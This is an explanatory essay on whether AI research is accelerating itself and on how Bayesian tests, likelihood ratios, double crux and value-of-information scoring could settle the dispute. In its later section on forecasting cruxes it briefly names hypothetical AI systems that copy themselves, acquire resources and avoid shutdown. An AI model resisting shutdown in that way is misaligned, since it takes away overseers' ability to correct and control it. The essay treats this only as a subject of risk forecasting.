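# Which observations would settle whether AI progress is accelerating itself?

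## What do the two sides disagree about?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) hand a growing share of that work to their own AI systems. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, a British government guide from November 2026, these systems write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. This could create a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which in turn produces more capable AI.

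People who follow the field disagree about how much AI progress speeds up further AI progress. Some hold the self-acceleration view, that AI's contribution to AI research is causing progress to accelerate in a compounding way, or will do so. Others hold the input-driven view, that the pace of progress follows growth in chips, spending, data and staff, and that AI's contribution is too small or too constrained to compound.

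The idea behind the debate dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and predicted an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Good's argument gives a reason to expect a loop in which machines design better machines, but it leaves open whether each round would be quicker than the last. The two sides now disagree mostly about how to answer that question.

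### Where AI progress comes from

Developers can improve AI by using more computing power and data, or by making better use of what they have. Software progress means getting more capability from the same computing power through better algorithms, data and training methods. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also count "scaffolding", the code around a model that lets it use tools or work alongside other models. The gains can be large. Eth and Davidson cite a finding by the AI company OpenAI that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

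Software progress itself depends on research labour and experimental compute. Research labour is the thinking and coding that goes into AI research, whether a person or an AI system does it. Experimental compute is the computing power a company uses to run research experiments rather than to serve customers. Researchers need it because they have to test ideas for better training methods on real chips, usually in many variants.

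AI contributes labour to AI research, but it does not by itself bring a company more chips or data. The blogger Linch (2026) makes this point in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, noting that physicists at Los Alamos who thought twice as fast would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time.

Over a longer period, AI could also help with chips. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) distinguishes a software loop, a chip-technology loop (AI designs better chips) and a chip-production loop (AI and robots build more of them). Training a new leading model takes about three months, while building a new chip factory takes years. Most of the argument is therefore about software, where a loop could run fastest.

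### When a loop compounds

Research usually gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so a feedback loop can increase research effort without accelerating progress. Whether progress accelerates, stays steady or slows depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains r with a toy system in which 200 units of input yield 20 units of output. The system reinvests a tenth of that output, 2 units, as new input, so input grows by 1%. If input doubles to 400 and output also doubles, to 40, the system reinvests 4 units and input still grows by 1%. If output instead doubles twice, to 80, the system reinvests 8 units and input grows by 2%. By the same arithmetic, if output rises only to about 28, input grows by about 0.7%.

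| Cumulative input | Growth rate if r = 0.5 | Growth rate if r = 1 | Growth rate if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 400 | 0.7% | 1% | 2% |
| 800 | 0.5% | 1% | 4% |

Each doubling of input multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power (r − 1). If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long, so progress slows even though AI is still improving AI. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential at a constant rate, which doesn't count as acceleration in this debate. Forethought uses that word only when each step in capability, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, arrives sooner than the last.

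Human population growth is a historical case of r above 1. The population took roughly 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, but only about 40 to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion, because more people meant more farmers and also more inventors of farming methods. Such growth eventually nears a physical limit, where r drops below 1 and growth levels off, so even people who think AI progress is accelerating itself expect an S-shaped curve. For AI software, some published estimates of r are above 1 and others are below.

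An r above 1 is also not sufficient. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI note that if research needs both labour and experimental compute, and compute stands still, compute ends up limiting research output whatever the value of r. This limit is called a compute bottleneck, and it arises because more research labour cannot replace missing experimental compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes a calculation in which software progress levels off at about 30 times today's pace, however many AI researchers a company adds, if compute stays fixed and labour is a fairly poor substitute for it. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the compute that experiments need in the past, so the same chips may run more experiments as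 software improves.

AI progress could be fast even with a bottleneck, though the word tends to suggest slow progress. For example, a bottleneck that capped the pace at 30 times today's would still allow extraordinary progress.

### Three hypotheses

People often argue about "AI speeding up AI" as if it were a single claim. It covers at least three.

One view is that AI adds little to the pace of research. AI systems may write large amounts of code, but that hardly speeds up research if writing code was never what slowed it down.

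Another possibility is a one-time speed-up. A laboratory that used to make one unit of progress a year might hand its coding and routine experiments to AI, then make three units every year from then on. The usual reason for expecting this is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up part of a job helps only until the remaining parts take up most of the time. If AI makes half the work a hundred times faster and the other half stays the same, the whole job goes just under twice as fast. A millionfold speed-up of AI's half would barely improve on that.

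The self-acceleration view would be right if the speed-up compounds, with each gain in capability making the next one arrive faster. A laboratory would then make one unit of progress in the first period, two in the second and four in the third.

The size of a speed-up is a poor guide to whether it is one-time or compounding. Forethought distinguishes the initial jump from automating software research from what happens afterwards, and reports "very speculative" estimates that the jump would be 2 to 20 times. The jump could be large because leading laboratories had only a few hundred people on this work in early 2025, and automation could supply the equivalent of millions. Yet even a twentyfold jump would be a one-time speed-up if r were below 1 afterwards, while a 20% gain could be the start of a compounding one.

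The popular term "recursive self-improvement" does not help much here. The AI Security Institute uses it to mean full automation of the process. A fully automated laboratory whose r was 0.5 would meet that definition even as its progress slowed down. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan complained that a company could claim the milestone for anything from little more than an automated search over a model's settings to replacing the creativity of the whole world's AI researchers.

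### Who holds which view

Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, have done much of the modelling behind the self-acceleration view. In a March 2025 note, they put the chance that the software loop alone would sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, once AI has fully automated the work. The figure rises to about 75% if AI also improves chip technology, and to about 90% if AI and robots build the chips as well. These estimates exclude the effects of regulation and any other human decision to slow down.

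The higher figures make the two views harder to separate. If AI designs and builds the chips, then growth in chips is part of the feedback loop, and progress could both follow compute and be driven by AI. The disagreement is clearest when it is about software progress with compute held fixed.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, is more confident. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its members expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and come out far more capable. They think AI companies will adopt new models internally with little delay, because these companies face little regulation and know the tools better than anyone.

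Nathan Lambert takes the other side in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), published in his newsletter, Interconnects. He accepts that AI models are becoming central to their own development but expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. Lambert's reasons come from how laboratories work. Agents are good at raising a single score, while leading researchers have to make many ideas work together without making the model worse at other things. Each extra agent also helps less than the one before. Many researchers can direct three or four at once, few can find useful work for 30 or 40, and almost nobody could think up 300 tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Finally, people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power, though Lambert considers this a minor constraint.

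The argument about running out of tasks depends on the assumption that a human has to think of them. Lambert expects AI models to have the same problem. Someone on the self-acceleration side would say that choosing tasks is another skill the models can learn.

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out their framework, "AI as normal technology", in April 2025. They compare AI's eventual importance to that of the industrial revolution and expect its effects to take decades. Their case on self-improvement rests on the difference between tasks with a checkable answer and open-ended research. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026), they describe giving leading agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The papers' original authors rejected both results. According to the abstract of the underlying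 study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents did all the engineering unaided but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. Narayanan and Kapoor call the findings tentative.

Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with the AI Futures Project is partly about how quickly the economy absorbs new technology, not whether AI progress is accelerating itself. Their main thesis is that the economy absorbs it slowly, and they have written that this would hold even if research methods improved arbitrarily fast. Narayanan now says that self-improvement is achievable in the laboratory but denies that it would lead to superintelligence or mass unemployment. So evidence about how quickly hospitals or law firms adopt AI, which the two groups argue over at length, cannot settle whether r is above 1.

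*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a more formal version of the input-driven view. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete, in human working time. In its model, algorithms improve in step with experimental compute, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute. The research note acknowledges that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a software-only explosion from the start. The model therefore shows what the input-driven view predicts but cannot count as evidence for that view.

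Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, leans towards the view that AI progress is accelerating itself. Its essay *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes three possible futures: progress stalls, efficiency gains compound while humans still choose directions, or AI builds its successors alone. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote it, think the evidence points to the second. They argue that gains would compound even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, because each person would direct far more work than before. This argument is incomplete, because directing ten times as much work speeds up progress only once unless the multiple keeps rising. The essay also mentions that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at the company.

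### What both sides accept

None of these people expects AI progress to be slow. Lambert foresaw "a year (or more) of rapid progress", and Narayanan and Kapoor expect quick gains wherever success is easy to check. Neither side's argument depends on a sudden break in the trend. When Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that automation would increase gradually, the AI Futures Project agreed but replied that a smooth curve can still be terrifyingly steep.

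Both sides also accept that AI helps with research. Few people on either side still think it adds little, and the evidence has moved against that view. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company thinks this figure is somewhat too high. In November METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they would previously have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence METR found most useful.

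A doubled pace of progress is equally consistent with a one-time speed-up and the early part of a compounding one. Linch infers that AI must have sped up research labour by far more than double, since labour is only one of several inputs. Someone who thinks inputs drive progress could use the same inference to estimate how much extra labour is wasted when compute is scarce.

So both sides keep their views after seeing the same news. In 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that coding agents had improved faster over a few months than its members had expected, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, lowered his estimate of how capable AI must be to automate coding. Lambert called the same boom in coding agents a huge step but saw no fundamental change that would make progress take off.

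Making progress on this disagreement requires a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor have come close to naming one. They say that if the remaining obstacles to fully automated research turn out to be easy to remove, "we should expect dramatic returns". *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also tries to identify the assumptions behind the disagreement and the evidence that could bear on them.

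Opponents can also investigate the question together through an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which they agree on the test, and on what each side expects, before they see the result. Narayanan and Kapoor want "adversarial collaborators" on the core team of their future evaluations, and their group has already written an article with the AI Futures Project.

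## What makes an observation move both sides?

An observation is evidence for one view over another only if it was more likely under that view. I. J. Good, the mathematician who predicted an intelligence explosion, shows how to measure this in *Weight of Evidence* by comparing a fair die with a loaded one that lands on six a third of the time. A six is twice as likely with the loaded die, so rolling one doubles the odds that the die is loaded. Rolling anything else has a probability of 2/3 with the loaded die and 5/6 with the fair one, so it multiplies those odds by 4/5.

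This multiplier is the likelihood ratio: the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Bayes' rule gives its effect on a person's beliefs:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9 and 80% to odds of 4 to 1. A diagnostic observation has a likelihood ratio far from 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the odds stay the same, however impressive the observation is. For instance, METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic has a ratio of about 1 because it is about equally likely whether the speed-up is one-time or compounding.

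### An event that both sides read alike

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a sceptic gives the self-acceleration view a probability of 10% and a proponent gives it 80%. Both think that if the self-acceleration view is right, a laboratory has a 60% chance of doubling its pace of software progress within a year without adding experimental compute. If the input-driven view is right, they both put the chance at 5%.

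The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.05, or 12. If the event happens, the sceptic's odds rise from 1:9 to 12:9, a probability of about 57%, and the proponent's rise from 4:1 to 48:1, or about 98%. If it does not happen, the ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.95, or about 0.42, and their probabilities fall to about 4% and 63%. The gap between them shrinks from 70 percentage points to 41 if the event happens and to 58 if it doesn't.

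Good preferred the logarithm of the ratio, which he called the weight of evidence. Alan Turing had used the same quantity in wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park and named its unit the "ban". A tenth of a ban is a deciban. On this scale the sceptic starts at −9.5 decibans and the proponent at +6.0, and the event adds 10.8 to each.

Logarithms are convenient because the weights of independent observations add up. Two independent events with a ratio of 12 each would take the sceptic from 10% to 94%. But the events have to be independent under each hypothesis. If one new coding model causes both a faster release schedule and a jump in test scores, counting both at full weight counts the model twice.

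The logarithmic scale also shows that evidence that two people interpret the same way never changes the distance between their odds. The proponent's odds are 36 times the sceptic's both before and after the event. Their probabilities get closer only because both approach 0% or 100%, and weak evidence may not bring them closer at all. A ratio of 1.5 would move the pair to 14% and 86%, a slightly wider gap than before. In this example, favourable evidence narrows the gap only if its ratio is above 2.25.

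### When the sides disagree about the likelihoods

Now suppose the sceptic thinks the event is 50% likely even if the input-driven view is right, because handing the coding to AI might double the pace once without making progress compound. The sceptic's likelihood ratio is then only 1.2. The event moves the sceptic from 10% to about 12%, while the proponent still rises to 98%.

| | Sceptic | Proponent | Gap in points |
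|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 10% | 80% | 70 |
| It happens; both use 5% | 57% | 98% | 41 |
| It does not happen; both use 5% | 4% | 63% | 58 |
| It happens; sceptic uses 50% | 12% | 98% | 86 |
| It does not happen; sceptic uses 50% | 8% | 63% | 55 |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures.)

The event that should have brought the two sides together has pushed them further apart, though neither has reasoned badly. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 amounts to less than one deciban, which Good thought was about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can detect, so the sceptic would hardly notice a reason to reconsider.

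Asking each side how likely the event is would not reveal this problem in advance. Averaging over both hypotheses, the sceptic now gives the event a 51% chance and the proponent gives it 49%, so they seem to agree almost perfectly. When they shared the 5% figure, their forecasts were about 10% and 49%. Opponents therefore have to agree on how likely the event is under each hypothesis, as well as on which event to watch for. The agreement can be rough. If the proponent's numbers stay the same, the event still narrows the gap as long as the sceptic gives it less than about a 17% chance under the input-driven view.

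Such disputes can arise because the input-driven view covers several possibilities. *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, by Good, includes the rule that the ratio for a compound hypothesis like this one is the average of the ratios for its parts, weighted by how probable each part is. Suppose both people agree that the event cannot happen if AI adds little to research, and that it has a 50% chance if AI provides a one-time speed-up. Someone who thinks the one-time speed-up accounts for a tenth of the input-driven view's probability will give the event a 5% chance under that view, while someone who thinks it accounts for all of that probability will give it 50%.

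They can resolve this by treating "AI adds little" and "AI provides a one-time speed-up" as separate hypotheses. The event would rule out the first but would barely distinguish a one-time speed-up from a compounding one. Few people still defend the first hypothesis, so the sceptic's 50% is probably the more realistic figure for an event of this kind.

*Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) explains more generally when the same evidence can drive people apart. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff had shown that public evidence cannot move two people in opposite directions on a single question if they agree on the likelihoods. It can when two questions are linked, as in Danenberg's example. One person gives a 62.5% chance that the more liberal policy is best on the economy, and the same chance on immigration. Another person gives 37.5% for each. They then learn that the right answers go together,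 but not which answers are right. The more liberal person rises to 75% on both issues and the other falls to 25%.

Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a study proved that progress will compound if, and only if, small experiments can replace large ones. People who already expected progress to compound and small experiments to suffice would become more confident of both, and people who doubted both would doubt them more. Time may not resolve the disagreement either. Classic theorems show that Bayesians who keep seeing the same information tend to converge, but Danenberg cites later work in which even slight uncertainty about the likelihoods leaves substantial, permanent disagreement.

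### Choosing what to look for

Two people planning a test have to judge it before they know the result. In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging experiments meant to gain knowledge, rather than to reach a decision, by how much they should reduce uncertainty on average. He measured uncertainty with Claude Shannon's entropy, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain.

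The sceptic at 10% begins with 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If the event happens, the sceptic moves to 57% and becomes less certain, with 0.99 bits. If it does not happen, 0.26 bits remain. The sceptic gives these two results probabilities of 10.5% and 89.5%, so the expected remaining uncertainty is 0.34 bits and the expected information gain is 0.13 bits. The proponent's expected gain is 0.17 bits. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, note that expected gain can never be negative, even though particular results can increase uncertainty.

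The same calculation shows why dramatic events often make poor tests: they are unlikely on either view. Suppose the chance that a laboratory makes ten years' worth of progress in one month of the coming year is 1% under the self-acceleration view and 0.01% under the input-driven view. Because the ratio is 100, the event would raise the sceptic's probability of self-acceleration from 10% to 92%, and the proponent's to nearly 100%. But the sceptic gives the event only about one chance in 900, and the proponent one in 125. If it doesn't happen, as both expect, the sceptic's probability falls only from 10% to 9.9%.

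| Observation | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it does not | Sceptic's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled pace, 5% likely under the input-driven view | 12 | 0.42 | 0.13 bits |
| Doubled pace, 50% likely under the input-driven view | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.003 bits |
| Ten years' progress in a month | 100 | 0.99 | 0.003 bits |

The sceptic can expect to learn about as little from the dramatic event as from the event whose meaning the two sides dispute. In each case, that is less than a fortieth of what the sceptic can expect to learn from the shared test. A useful observation must have a reasonable chance of producing a likelihood ratio far from 1.

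Ginebra (2007) shows in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* that the information in an experiment amounts to how widely its likelihood ratios vary. If a hypothesis is false, the average ratio in its favour is exactly 1 for every experiment, as Turing discovered, so the average cannot distinguish good experiments from bad ones. In the shared example, the ratio is 12 in 5% of cases and 0.42 in the other 95%, which averages to 1. This also limits how often evidence misleads people. If the self-acceleration view is false, a test can favour it by a factor of 12 or more at most one time in 12.

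One simple way to choose among several tests is to pick the one where the rival predictions differ most. William Hunter and Albey Reiner proposed this rule in 1965, and *GPdoemd* (2018), a paper about software for designing experiments, describes it as the field's basic principle. In *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models* (1967), Box and Hill replaced it with a version of expected information, because the simpler rule ignores measurement noise and uncertainty within each model.

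Suppose the self-acceleration view implies that staff at AI labs will report a tenfold speed-up, and the input-driven view implies a fourfold one. These predictions are far apart, but staff could easily misjudge their productivity by that much. A smaller difference in something people can measure precisely, such as the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score, might separate the views better. The views also leave important numbers open. Someone who thinks r is above 1, but can't say whether it is 1.1 or 3, has to allow for a wide range of growth rates, and the lower ones may look much like steady progress.

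According to *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019), the experiment that maximises expected information can be less likely than another to lead to the right conclusion, whichever hypothesis is true. So opponents who need an answer by a certain date might reasonably choose a different test from opponents who want to learn as much as possible.

### How far people can expect to move

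A forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. In the shared example, the sceptic sees a 10.5% chance of ending at 57% and an 89.5% chance of ending at about 4.5%, which averages to 10%. If the average were higher, the sceptic would already have a reason to raise the current figure.

This limits how much movement a very confident person can expect. Someone who gives the self-acceleration view 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of moving to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Even a 10% chance is possible only if every other result would move them to zero. Their chance of moving to 50% can be at most 0.2%. Similarly, a confident proponent at 80% can expect at most a 25% chance of falling to 20%.

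A sceptic who says that nothing likely to happen next year would change their mind much may therefore be reasoning correctly. Being unable to name any possible result with a likelihood ratio far from 1 would be a worse sign. But someone who puts the probability at 0.1% today, and sees an even chance of putting it at 1% in a year, should already put it at 0.5% or more.

The limit applies only to how people expect their own beliefs to change. The proponent thinks the event in the shared example has a 49% chance, and so expects the sceptic to end up at about 30% on average. The sceptic thinks the event is unlikely, and expects the proponent to fall to about 66%. Each expects the test to bring the other closer, which gives both a reason to agree to it. Forecasters have developed two scores for ranking questions by their expected effects. The value of information measures the effect on one person's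 forecast, and the value of discrimination measures the effect on a disagreement between two people.

### Tests that a false view would probably fail

Scientists can arrive at much of the same advice without assigning probabilities to their theories. *Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964) argued that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing faster than other fields because their researchers routinely wrote down several hypotheses, then designed experiments in which each possible result would exclude at least one. For example, after James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA has two strands, biologists could ask whether the strands stay together or separate when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl labelled DNA with isotopes and showed that they separate.

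Platt also thought that working with several hypotheses makes science less personal, because researchers with only one theory become attached to it. That advice suits a debate between two camps, but his demand that experiments rule hypotheses out is harder to meet. Both views of AI progress allow for many growth rates, and few observations would be impossible under either. *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration* (Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston, 2023) recommends that opponents also run studies that are informative without being decisive, and keep track of how much support each theory has, which amounts to adding up weights of evidence.

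In *Severe Testing* (2025), the philosopher Deborah Mayo sets a different standard, holding that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. In the shared example, the self-acceleration view faces a fairly severe test, because if it is false and the input-driven view is true, the event has a 95% chance of not happening. With the sceptic's 50% figure, the self-acceleration view would pass half the time even if it were false. The severity of the test does not depend on whether someone's starting probability is 10% or 80%.

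van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, reply that severity depends on the rival hypothesis. One white swan is enough to separate "90% of swans are white" from "all swans are black". Separating it from "fewer than 80% of swans are white" takes a large sample. They argue that Bayesians can account for severity when they design a test, by preferring specific predictions that are likely to produce strong evidence one way or the other. For instance, a forecast of rain in Turin on the third, fourth and seventh of next month is much riskier than a forecast of three rainy days, and its success would be more impressive.

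Mayo uses the same swan to show the danger of comparing only two hypotheses. The white swan favours "90% are white" over "all are black" by an infinite factor, but it is very little evidence about whether 90% is the right figure. Huan and colleagues mention a related limitation of the usual method for choosing tests between models, which is that it assumes one of the models is true. For AI, this is a strong reason to keep the one-time speed-up as a separate hypothesis. Otherwise the evidence could strongly favour self-acceleration over the idea that AI adds little, even though no one had tested whether progress compounds.

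Mayo's other objection concerns evidence that people select after seeing the results. Suppose a commentator follows 20 independent indicators. Each has a 60% chance of jumping if the self-acceleration view is right and a 5% chance if the input-driven view is right. The commentator then publishes one that jumped. Taken alone, it has a likelihood ratio of 12. But even if the input-driven view is right, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will jump. A reader who knows only that the commentator found one that jumped should use a ratio of about 1.6. Bayesians can make this correction if they know how many indicators the commentator followed, but readers rarely know this. If the two sides choose the indicator before any indicator has moved, the ratio stays at 12.

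## How are cruxes found and scored?

Opponents who want to choose an indicator in advance can look for candidates in conversation, or researchers can collect ideas from many people and ask forecasters to score each one.

### Double crux

Duncan Sabien's *Double crux* (2017) describes the conversational method, which the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught at its workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about a claim, A, look for a second claim, B, that they also disagree about. B has to be a crux for both of them, meaning that the person who believes A would give it up on learning that B is false, and the person who rejects A would accept it on learning that B is true.

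In CFAR's example, A is that middle school students should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. B is still disputed, but it is easier to investigate than A. If B is too vague to check, the pair can look for a crux of B, and so on until they reach something they can research or test.

The pair begin by defining their terms, preferably with numbers and specific cases, because this resolves some disagreements. Each person then lists their cruxes before hearing the other's, and they compare lists. When they find a shared crux, they imagine it turning out true and then false, and check whether they would change their minds.

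For AI progress, one double crux might be whether small experiments can replace large ones. It qualifies if a proponent would stop expecting progress to compound after learning that small experiments can't do this, and a sceptic would start expecting it after learning that they can.

CFAR counts finding B as a success even before anyone knows whether B is true, because the two people now agree on what the answer depends on. They still have to settle B, and their agreement may not bring them closer on A. It can even push them further apart, as Danenberg's example of two linked policy questions showed.

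The definition is also very strict. If B would settle A for both people whichever way it turned out, they are treating the two claims as equivalent, and few facts that anyone can check soon are equivalent to a claim about the long-term course of AI. CFAR allows for looser cases, such as a person with eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough. It also admits that searching for cruxes is the weakest part of its method. The essay contains no trials of the technique and only asks readers for anecdotes, and Sabien's handbook version, also called *Double Crux*, is still labelled "preliminary/tentative".

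### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has searched for cruxes more systematically, using interviews to build "conditional trees", which are diagrams of events that make an outcome more or less likely. In an invented medical example, learning that someone is vaccinated halves their chance of infection, and then learning that they have been exposed multiplies it by 3.5.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied the method to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters, generalists with outstanding forecasting records. Each interview lasted about an hour and began with the person's current forecast. The interviewee then brainstormed events that would change it substantially, chose one, and gave a new forecast assuming it had happened. Still assuming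 that event, they looked for another at a later date, typically moving from 2030 to 2050 and then 2070. Each event needed at least a 10% chance of happening, given the earlier ones. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their ideas led to a top-scoring question.

Most of the ideas were too loose to forecast. "Major progress in interpretability by 2030", for instance, doesn't specify how much progress in understanding the inner workings of AI models would count as major. A team of writers turned the ideas into 75 questions with precise criteria. They looked for ways a question could resolve "yes" without the intended event happening, or "no" even though it happened. They also adjusted thresholds that made an answer almost certain.

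Eight superforecasters then scored the questions. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of them with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best of the 13, about AI causing large-scale deaths and society responding ineffectively, would give the forecasters 6.3% of the information they would get from knowing the final answer, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question.

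This is decent evidence that asking experts for informative events works better than picking popular questions, though there were only eight forecasters and the platforms had not chosen their questions for this purpose. The scores measure how informative the questions are to superforecasters who were fairly sceptical about AI risk, and may differ for other people. Even the best question would leave nearly all of the uncertainty unresolved.

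### Sifting the ideas

In 2023 the Institute brought together 11 people sceptical about existential risk from AI and 11 concerned about it to look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The project barely changed anyone's forecast. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how the project sorted through the candidate cruxes.

Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes, usually with a moderator. The calls and an online forum helped participants and researchers come up with about 250 ideas, and they also considered some from the conditional trees interviews. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about 11 promising ideas into questions, which participants answered in about ten minutes each. After 33 of these "flash" forecasts, the researchers wrote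 more rigorous versions of the four best candidates and asked participants to spend about an hour on each.

For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe would be if it did. The researchers used these answers and each participant's current forecast to calculate that participant's forecast if the crux did not happen.

### Value of information

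The value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to a crux to improve their forecast on the main question. The Institute measures it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one forecast is from another. If someone's forecast moves from p to q, then

KL(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the average improvement in their logarithmic score from using q instead of p, if q is the right probability. (The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened.) Suppose a person's forecast is u, they give the crux a probability of c, and they would move to u₁ if it happened and u₀ if it did not. Then

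VOI = c × KL(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × KL(u₀, u)

In one of the Institute's examples, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and if that happened she would raise her forecast to 28%. To be consistent, she would have to lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. With logarithms to base 10, the calculation is:

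KL(28%, 20%) = 0.00797

KL(15.7%, 20%) = 0.00267

VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045

This measure is the same as Lindley's expected information gain, apart from the base of the logarithm. The number means little by itself, partly because someone already nearly certain has little left to learn. Even a question that revealed the final answer would have a VOI of only 0.0034 for someone who gives the outcome a 0.1% chance, compared with 0.24 for someone who gives it 25%.

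The Institute therefore also reports each score as a percentage of the maximum, which is the VOI of learning the final answer. Alice's maximum is 0.217, so her crux scores about 2.1%. Suppose another person's forecast is 25%, and a question is about an event with a 20% chance of happening. The question would score about 5% if the forecast would fall to 6.2% when the event happened and rise to 29.7% when it didn't.

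Alice's score of 2.1% is similar to those of the questions that the concerned group found most informative, but the question behind it provides only weak evidence. Its likelihood ratio is about 1.6 if the event happens and 0.74 if it doesn't. In the earlier invented example about a laboratory doubling its pace of software progress, both people accepted a likelihood ratio of 12. That test would score 28% for the sceptic and 23% for the proponent, but real opponents may struggle to find one as informative.

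### Red flags

Some people use "crux" for any event that would change their mind, however unlikely it is. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a red flag if it would greatly increase someone's estimate of the risk, and a green flag if it would greatly reduce it. One red flag for the sceptics was a pair of AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. This would have raised the median sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the median sceptic gave it only about a 0.2% chance, so its value of information (VOI) was low. A green flag for the concerned group was a theoretical solution to the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. This would have lowered the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to 2%, but the median concerned participant gave it only a 5% chance.

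Red flags matter if a person underestimates how likely they are. The Institute calculated how much each group would learn from a crux if the other group's probability for it were right. For a question about whether evaluators would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, using the other group's probability raised the sceptics' median value of information (VOI) more than a hundredfold. Such a question could be worth watching even if the sceptics expect to learn little from it.

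### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much their disagreement should shrink, on average, once they know the answer. The Institute measures disagreement by adding the KL divergences in both directions:

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

If two people's forecasts are a and b now, a₁ and b₁ if the crux happens, and a₀ and b₀ if it does not, then

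VOD = D(a, b) − [w × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − w) × D(a₀, b₀)]

Here w is a compromise between their two estimates of how likely the crux is. The Institute calculates it by multiplying their odds, taking the square root, and converting the result into a probability.

In another of the Institute's examples, Alice puts the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive at 99%, and Bob puts it at 1%. They agree that the chance of "AI doom" is 60% if AGI arrives. If it doesn't, Alice still puts the chance of doom at 60%, while Bob puts it at 0.4%. Their overall forecasts of doom are therefore 60% and 1%.

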